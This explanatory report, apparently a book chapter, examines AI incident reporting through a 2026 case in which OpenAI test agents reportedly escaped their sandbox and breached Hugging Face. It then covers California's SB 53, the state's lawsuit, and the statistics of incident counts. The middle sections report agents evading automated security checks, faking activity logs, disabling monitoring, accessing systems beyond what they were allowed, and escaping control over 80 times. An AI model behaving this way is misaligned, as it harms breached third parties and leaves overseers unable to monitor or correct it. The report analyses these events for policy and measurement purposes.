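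The deployer field would have been the easiest to get wrong on 16 July, when the correct entry was "unknown". Hugging Face compared the event to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been expecting, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Many readers would have pictured a criminal who had used an AI agent to attack the company. No such person existed, so an editor who entered "hackers" as the deployer would have been wrong.

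OpenAI belongs in both the developer and deployer fields from 21 July because it had built the models and was running them. The AI Incident Database made the same choice for the Medicare breach. A company can be a deployer without having wanted the outcome, so the label is consistent with OpenAI's account that nobody directed the attack.

OpenAI's admission also lets an editor drop "reportedly" from the title, but it does not establish how many models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and referred to a more capable unreleased model, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three. An editor would list the models OpenAI had identified and could mention the third in the description, attributing it to the press. By late August the description could add that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack and that about 700 agents took part.

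Choosing the main date takes some care, even with good evidence. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, but the activity inside its systems lasted only about two and a half days. If that activity ended on 13 July, the agents got in on 10 or 11 July, and a record dated 9 July would be a day or two early.

The table lists only Hugging Face as a harmed party because in July nobody knew whether customers' data had been taken. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer data sets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. It said it had found no effect on other customers' models or data. Editors could then add the owners of the five data sets as a class of harmed parties.

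OpenAI's August report describes at least one more event, in which agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. That would make OpenAI the developer, the deployer and the harmed party. OpenAI says this event was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, so if editors accepted it, it would need its own record, linked to the breach's record as a related incident.

The OECD's monitor could easily have counted the attack twice. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's. An entry about an unidentified agent and a later one about OpenAI would also have had rather different summaries, so the software's duplicate check might not have matched them.

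### The attack under the four legal categories

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 required reports in July. Arnold and Llerena wrote that month, in an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that the attack did not fit three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident because it did not cause the harm they require.

Nobody has reported a death or an injury, so the category for model weights does not apply. The agents' conduct fits the definition of a catastrophic risk rather well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far too small to meet that definition.

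California says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, and its main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is still not reportable under the loss-of-control category, because nobody was hurt.

#### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves deception of the developer, with its exemption for tests of deception and its requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, there was no public account of whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In findings published in August, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had tried to avoid automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, though they seemed to make less effort to avoid being noticed by people. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a direct way to deceive a company that monitors its models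 through logs.

The law's exemption covers deception only in an evaluation designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the attack arguably falls outside the exemption. KQED reported in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this reading seems too broad. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites concealment, because a good hacker avoids detection. That is a fair point about hiding from the target's defences, but it is less convincing about hiding from OpenAI's own monitoring, which was not part of the exercise.

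The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Almost any gain in capability makes a model potentially more dangerous, and a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from 50 deaths. However, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That statement would strongly support an argument that the attack demonstrated an increased risk, but OpenAI was speaking about AI in general, and the law concerns a foreseeable risk of mass harm from one developer's models.

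#### Three readings of the same law

Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is "far from clear" whether the law required a report of the attack, and that existing laws would miss many similar events anyway. Journalists were more certain. KQED told its readers that the law did not require a report, but its summary of the law covered only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm and left out deception. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that existing disclosure rules did not cover the attack.

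The most authoritative statement came from Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, who said at the legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack fell below the threshold. He spoke 16 days before the two reports came out, although OpenAI had already presented some findings at a security conference. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't explain why this incident fell below the threshold.

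The press reports made the law look clearer than it is. Cal OES has given its view, but no court has interpreted the deception category. On the evidence available since late August, the agents probably deceived OpenAI outside a test of deception. The case then depends on how much the risk must rise to count as "materially increased", and reasonable lawyers could disagree about that.

A later disclosure may fit the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively in ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply, though it would still have to be determined whether the deception increased risk.

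#### What a report to the state would have added

Suppose that OpenAI had decided to file. Its public statement of 21 July already contained much of what SB 53 requires in a report.

Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know at that point: how secure the test environment was, what pressure the instructions put on the agents, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and to warn those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A report with only the required items would have answered none of these questions. The last one turned out to matter because OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet in May.

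The public record was therefore more informative than the minimum legal report would have been, but only because both companies chose to speak publicly. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

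The suit's two claims rest on older, broader laws, so it does not depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes both. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is for *public nuisance*, conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

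The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's concession about early warnings partly supports the second allegation. But a sign that looks obvious after an attack may have looked like one of many anomalies in May, and the state will have to show what OpenAI's staff understood at the time.

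In an incident record, the claims that OpenAI was careless and misled the public still need "allegedly", even though OpenAI admits the break-in itself.

California wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as one violation, much as a database's total depends on what counts as one incident. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted misleading statements, or the people who relied on them, the total could be very different. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

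#### More than 80 incidents, of which 27 were public

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". By the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK. If those 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the larger number also exceeds what outside researchers had found on their own.

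The complaint's figure of 80 refers to losses of control and does not mean 80 successful attacks, but descriptions of it have already changed. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office has also described them as cyber incidents, which a reader could easily take to mean 80 break-ins.

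The complaint includes a mild example of loss of control. It alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but staff did not intervene for another two hours, while the run continued. The delay is worrying, but the chatbot's owner apparently suffered no harm. Without evidence of harm or near harm, the AI Incident Database would probably classify this as an issue rather than an incident. The Medicare breach, another of the state's examples, is much more serious.

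Without a list of the 80, nobody outside can say how many resemble the chatbot episode and how many the Medicare breach. California says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

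OpenAI might say that it left the other incidents unpublished because its review was unfinished, which is plausible since it was still going through old tests in the autumn. It might also say that they were trivial, but that would fit poorly with the framework it published on 16 September. Under that framework, it would lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

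#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that it obstructed the investigation. It says it briefed the Attorney General's Office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state cites the Medicare breach in response. The breach shows that the attack was not isolated, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because it may have been serious and still less severe than an attack involving hundreds of agents.

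OpenAI also says that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems. OpenAI's complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it would not show that the company's own testing was safe. OpenAI cites its technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with outside investigators as evidence that it has been open.

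The suit may produce a better public record than SB 53 has. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. Any documents that reach the public court file could become source reports in a database. If the case settles before trial, most of the evidence could stay private, and the word "allegedly" would remain in the incident record.

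The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. SB 53 already covers internal use, so the main change would be a new kind of incident that doesn't have to involve injury.

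OpenAI defined that kind narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The Medicare breach probably would too, if the agency's internal files count as confidential. But an agent that took over OpenAI's own servers would not qualify, because OpenAI is not a third party. An agent that escaped only to consult a public chatbot would not qualify either. Many of the 80 losses of control might therefore fall outside the definition. The press accounts emphasise monitoring and are less clear about what OpenAI thinks developers should have to tell the state.

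OpenAI supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, so some critics doubt its motives. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and according to Politico it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In the resulting report, published in the same week as the lawsuit, a four-person panel recommends wider incident reporting and the 48-hour deadline, CalMatters reports. The panel members are Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; the Stanford professor Rob Reich; Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University.

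The panel also wants whistleblower protections to cover contractors and former employees. That could matter as much as the deadline, because people who have left a company can tell the state if the company failed to report an incident.

A 48-hour deadline on its own would have changed little in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI made its discovery on 21 July, a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. The shorter deadline matters more when only the company has noticed the event. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, so under a 48-hour rule that covered it, California would have received a report by 14 August. The Australian agency did not hear from OpenAI until September.

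None of these recommendations is law, so the 15-day deadline and the four existing categories still apply. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "full incident reporting".

### The dispute over the threshold

Mandatory reports are meant to give the government and the public timely and accurate information, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Arnold and Llerena argue for a lower reporting threshold because a law limited to deaths and enormous losses mostly produces reports of events that everyone would hear about anyway. They would require reports of stolen models and losses of control even when nobody has been harmed, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

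State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but feared that the bill would hold back innovation. The bill would also have required outside audits and an emergency shutdown mechanism, so his objection to it as a whole is little evidence of how burdensome filing more incident reports would be.

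Cost is the most common argument for keeping duties narrow. Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals would burden smaller developers and could form a "moat" around established ones (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. When Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress made a similar objection to the whole law (Jacobs, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*).

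These objections are stronger against constant monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, than against a short notice about something a company has already found. SB 53 also applies only to developers of very large models, which few small companies can afford to train.

A better argument for a narrow threshold is that too many reports could overwhelm the office receiving them. If one developer alone had more than 80 losses of control, reporting all of them could obscure the few that need urgent attention, particularly if each company used its own definition. Arnold and Llerena would handle this with short initial notices, fuller reports on request and regular summaries of less urgent events. They also want an agency that can refine the categories as it learns which reports are useful. They would allow more than the panel's 48 hours for events like the Hugging Face attack, so that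 engineers could contain the damage first.

Wider reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems. California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a rival that had never reviewed its old test runs would have faced fewer allegations. A broader duty to report would strengthen that incentive unless the law also required a minimum level of monitoring, as OpenAI proposed in August. Required monitoring would bring back the cost Kimura warned about, though a legislature could limit that cost by applying the rule only to the largest developers.

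## What incident counts can and cannot show

AI incident databases are best known for their yearly totals. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the AI Incident Database's total at 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The total had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. The report also says that the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

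Other publications repeat these figures, often with fewer caveats. Our World in Data republishes the AI Incident Database's series as *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), although the database leans towards English-language news and controversy alone does not qualify an event for inclusion. In TIME, Booth (2026) cites the rise immediately after saying that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer. Stanford HAI refers to "reported" and "documented" incidents, but notes that both collections show a sharp increase. Both depend heavily on the press, so greater interest among journalists would raise both counts.

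The comparison between the two years may be fairer than it looks. Stanford HAI warns that editors keep adding incidents to past years, but it had already reported 233 incidents for 2024 in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). If it reused that figure in the comparison, it counted each year's incidents soon after the year ended, so late reports had about the same time to arrive for both years.

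### Four factors behind one count

Even a fair comparison between two totals leaves open what caused the change. A yearly total is the product of four factors:

*records = events × share that becomes public × share that editors find and admit × records per event*

Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in a year, 30% become public, editors find and accept half of those, and each accepted event gets one record. The database then gains 150 records. The table shows four ways that number could rise by 50%, to 225. All the numbers in this example and the table are invented.

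| What changes | Events | Public | Admitted | Records per event | Records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (first year) | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 1 | 150 |
| More events happen | 1,500 | 30% | 50% | 1 | 225 |
| The press covers more of them | 1,000 | 45% | 50% | 1 | 225 |
| Editors find and admit more | 1,000 | 30% | 75% | 1 | 225 |
| Editors split events more finely | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 1.5 | 225 |

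Small changes also multiply. If all four factors rose by 11%, the total would rise by about half.

The third factor depends on a few people's interests and free time. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of submitters, mostly current or former editors, had each sent the AI Incident Database hundreds of source reports, while most submitters had sent only one. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect this cluster reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit. The number of source reports per incident is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter told them that he or she stopped looking for articles when they added nothing new or time ran out.

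The fourth factor can also fall below one, because a single record may cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many individual harms each record described. For chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the AI Incident Database had two records for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The 2025 estimate is at least 5,000 times the 2024 one, almost entirely because of two records. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms.

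A survey of companies does not rely on press reports. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey ran one in which the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is some evidence of a real increase at companies that already had problems, though companies may also have become better at noticing incidents. The survey does not cover China, and it is unlikely to detect harms that companies never hear about, such as most scams.

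### Why a count is not a rate

The number of harmful events depends on how much people use AI and how often that use causes harm, so a count alone cannot show which of the two has changed. For example, if use triples and the number of harmful events doubles, total harm has grown even though each use has become less likely to cause harm.

Self-driving vehicles are one of the few cases with usable figures for both incidents and use. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in the mandatory US crash reports, which mostly concern property damage. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

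The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate that Mengesha and colleagues projected from Waymo's published milestones and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those estimates would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, depending on which is used. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall does not depend on the averaging. However, the regulator changed its reporting rules in June 2025, which may have affected the crash count.

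For most AI systems, nobody outside the companies involved has even a rough denominator for an incident rate. Developers rarely publish how many people use a product for a given purpose, and employers and banks rarely publish how many decisions they automate. The denominator for deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because scammers don't report their failed attempts.

### A method for separating harm from use

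In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work with such incomplete data. The analyst starts with a precise question that specifies the people or systems at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the harmful event to count and the period. For the crashes above, the question was how many incidents involving injury or property damage occurred per million miles driven by self-driving vehicles on US public roads in a calendar year.

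Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total use for two periods. An authoritative source, such as crash filings, is best. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

Finally, the analyst classifies the change in harm per use between the two periods. Harm per use rises if harm grows faster than use, and falls if harm grows more slowly.

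| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Use falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is within about 5% of no change, the result is "unclassifiable". A simulation then varies the estimates within a margin of error that the analyst chooses and calculates the weight of each label. For the crashes, the label "mitigating" had a weight of 91%.

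The label "Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling, and it does not measure how large the harm is. A harm that kills thousands of people can get the same label as one that causes minor damage to a few cars.

#### The chatbot case

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. No source had this number, so they combined several. They estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week and applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then used OpenAI's data on how often its models had responded badly in such conversations.

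The result was about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore rose, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. In the simulation, the weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's account of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, and applied these shares to every company's chatbots. They acknowledge that this may hide differences between products. Chatbots that play a character are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, and most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers. A separate estimate for those chatbots could well show a rise.

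The decimal places also make the weights look more meaningful than they are. The simulation treats errors in the harm and use estimates as independent, but in this case the harm estimate was calculated from the use estimate. If the estimated number of conversations were 20% too high in both years, the share of bad responses would not change.

#### Cases without an answer

Three of the five published examples ended as "unclassifiable": AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the cyberattacks, one series of annual reports showed data breaches falling from 117 to 50 at large financial firms but rising from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. The organisations contributing data changed from year to year, so neither figure reliably showed the trend at large firms.

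These failures are arguably the method's most useful results, because they show what data someone would have to collect. Of the 44 professionals who answered a survey about the project, 42 said they would use its results if they could trust them.

### Databases as a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues also argue that, because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible, but the bound can be far below the true number. For deepfake investment scams, they found 21 matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2025. That year the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, so the true number may be far higher still.

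Incident counts give a minimum for each year, but they don't show whether the actual number rose or fell. The number of such scams could have fallen, for example from 90,000 in 2024 to 80,000 the next year, even though the database's records of them rose from 13 to 21.

Mengesha and colleagues call the recorded number a "hard" lower bound on the true harm. That claim is too strong, because the database is a collection of allegations. Of the 12 chatbot records for 2025, three described safety tests in which no user was at risk. A court may also find that a chatbot did not contribute to a death listed in the database. The recorded number is a firm lower bound only after someone has removed duplicates, general stories and cases with weak evidence.

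### Do people and software classify incidents alike?

Counts of a particular kind of harm also depend on who sorts the records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Language models could classify the whole database quickly if their judgements matched those of careful people.

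Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku picked out the same relevant incidents as human raters. The model's average kappa with the humans was 0.69 on injuries from self-driving vehicles, against 0.56 among the humans themselves, and 0.81 on chatbots and self-harm, against 0.68. The model therefore did about as well as another person would have, but each test had only three or four human raters. These are combined figures, and in the vehicle test the model agreed less with the humans on whether the harmful event in the question had occurred, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80 among the humans.

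*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports a much higher score. Its researchers asked a language model which work tasks AI had affected in each incident. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.89 with each other, and the model's kappa with their consensus answers was 0.76. Refining the instructions raised the model's kappa to 0.97, but the researchers tested the new instructions on the same 100 incidents, so the score on new incidents would probably be lower. The annotators had also judged whether they agreed with the model's answers instead of labelling the incidents themselves, which tends to make people agree with the model more.

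Types of harm seem especially hard to classify. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had three people label five AI security incidents, and they disagreed most about harm. On average, 71% of the labels used by either of two people were used by both, while ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 55%. Newer models would probably do better, but the people would still disagree.

Classifying incidents with several language models instead of one helps only partly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope, and flagged the ones the models disagreed on. This is a sensible way to find records that a person should check. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between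 people with different backgrounds.

### What the overlap between databases could reveal

Two databases may together have found most events if they list many of the same ones, but if they share few, many more are probably missing from both. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that on 5 May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657. Nobody appears to have published how many events the two had in common, and Mengesha and colleagues did not count those shared by the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor.

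Matching records of the same event across AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database would take considerable work. Agarwal and Nene compared the structure of the two databases in 2024 and found only five fields in common: identifying number, title, date, developer and deployer. Each database uses its own numbers and titles, and the two may give different dates for the same event.

#### A capture-recapture estimate

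*Capture-recapture* is a method that biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population and epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases of a disease went unrecorded. Suppose that one database lists 300 events and another lists 200, and that 60 events are on both lists. The first database has found 60 of the second one's 200 events, or 30%. If it has found 30% of all events too, there must be 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. In general:

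*estimated total = size of list A × size of list B / number on both lists*

The two databases together contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different events, so the estimate implies that 560 are missing from both.

The capture-recapture method estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two lists. It assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they rely on the same press coverage. Suppose 1,000 events occur but newspapers cover only 500, and two databases draw only on newspapers. The first contains 300 of the 500 (60%) and the second contains 200 (40%). If the two selections are independent among the covered events, 60% × 40% × 500 = 120 events appear in both. That is twice the 60 expected if the selections were independent across all 1,000 events, so the method gives an estimate of 300 × 200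 / 120 = 500 events instead of 1,000.

When two databases draw on the same newspapers, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many events the newspapers covered, but not how many they ignored. A larger overlap could therefore make the databases seem nearly complete even if both miss half of all events. Adding a list from hospitals, courts or regulators would help, as long as someone could match its entries with the others, but a third database based on the same newspapers would not.

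Failed matches cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation-safety records from many countries. It has records from more than one source for 10,757 events, 3.85% of the total. Before the researchers improved their matching, they had found 7,558 such events. The 42% increase came from recognising that existing records described the same event, not from adding records. If better matching raised the overlap in the first AI example by the same proportion, from 60 to 85, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to about 700.

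Shared sources make the estimate too low, and missed matches make it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and nobody yet knows how large either one is for AI incidents.

### Why public and legal totals cannot be added

Legal reports could supply the independent list that capture-recapture needs, because companies must file them whether or not a journalist has noticed the event. But California will publish only anonymised totals. Suppose its first annual summary counts 10 critical safety incidents, and a researcher finds 40 records in the AI Incident Database that seem to meet the same definition. Without names or dates to match the incidents, the researcher can say only that the two sources cover between 40 different events, if all 10 are also in the database, and 50, if none are.

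Capture-recapture estimates the total number of events from the overlap between lists, so it cannot help here, where the researcher cannot see the overlap. An overlap of 10 events would suggest a total of 40, and an overlap of 2 would suggest 200. If the lists shared no events, the formula would give no estimate.

The same problem has already come up with the 80 losses of control in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because outsiders can't tell which of them are in a public database.

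Totals from different authorities can also overlap. A single fatal loss of control could lead to legally required reports in California, New York and the EU. Mengesha and colleagues note that even within the EU, nobody has a mandate to combine the reports that national authorities and the AI Office receive.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The database and the legal reports would therefore cover different kinds of events even if their records were matched perfectly. A legal report may have no counterpart in the database because the public does not know about the event or because the event is not an incident under the database's rules.

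California's emergency services office could check each legal report against the public databases before it removes the names, then publish how many of the reported incidents were already listed, without naming any company. If six out of ten were listed, readers would know that the databases lacked the other four. The count would be the first real measurement of how much the public databases miss, at least for the narrow class of incidents that the law requires companies to report.

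### Uses that do not need a complete count

An incident database can help an engineer learn what has gone wrong with similar products even if it is incomplete and unrepresentative. A hospital about to buy software for predicting sepsis, for example, can benefit from one record of such software failing elsewhere. This was McGregor's original purpose for the AI Incident Database, and few of the problems with counts affect it. However, a search without results is weak evidence that a product is safe, and news stories often explain what happened but not why. Richards and colleagues cite several critics who make the second point. They also mention an exception, a 2022 study that identified 24 separate sources of risk from public reports on the fatal crash of Uber's test car in Tempe, including the official investigations.

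A database can also show that a type of harm occurs. If a company claims that its customer-service chatbot could never give an outsider control of an account, one well-documented case involving the same product refutes the claim. A legislator can use the records in the same way to decide whether a problem is real or hypothetical. For this purpose, the quality of the evidence matters far more than the number of records, so ten lawsuits with unproven allegations may be weaker evidence than one official finding.

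The third use is to compare how companies, governments and victims respond. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database does not cover all AI incidents, but their comparison does not need full coverage. They found seven incidents that drew a response and in which an organisation harmed users of a system it had both built and operated. In three, authorities held the organisation to account, partly by using existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the organisation mostly offered statements or temporarily switched off a feature. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

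Such comparisons can suggest what makes an organisation act, which in these cases was mostly a court or regulator with power over it. They are less reliable for estimating how often organisations act, because lawsuits and official inquiries generate news coverage. Incidents that lead to them are more likely to enter the database than similar incidents that were ignored.
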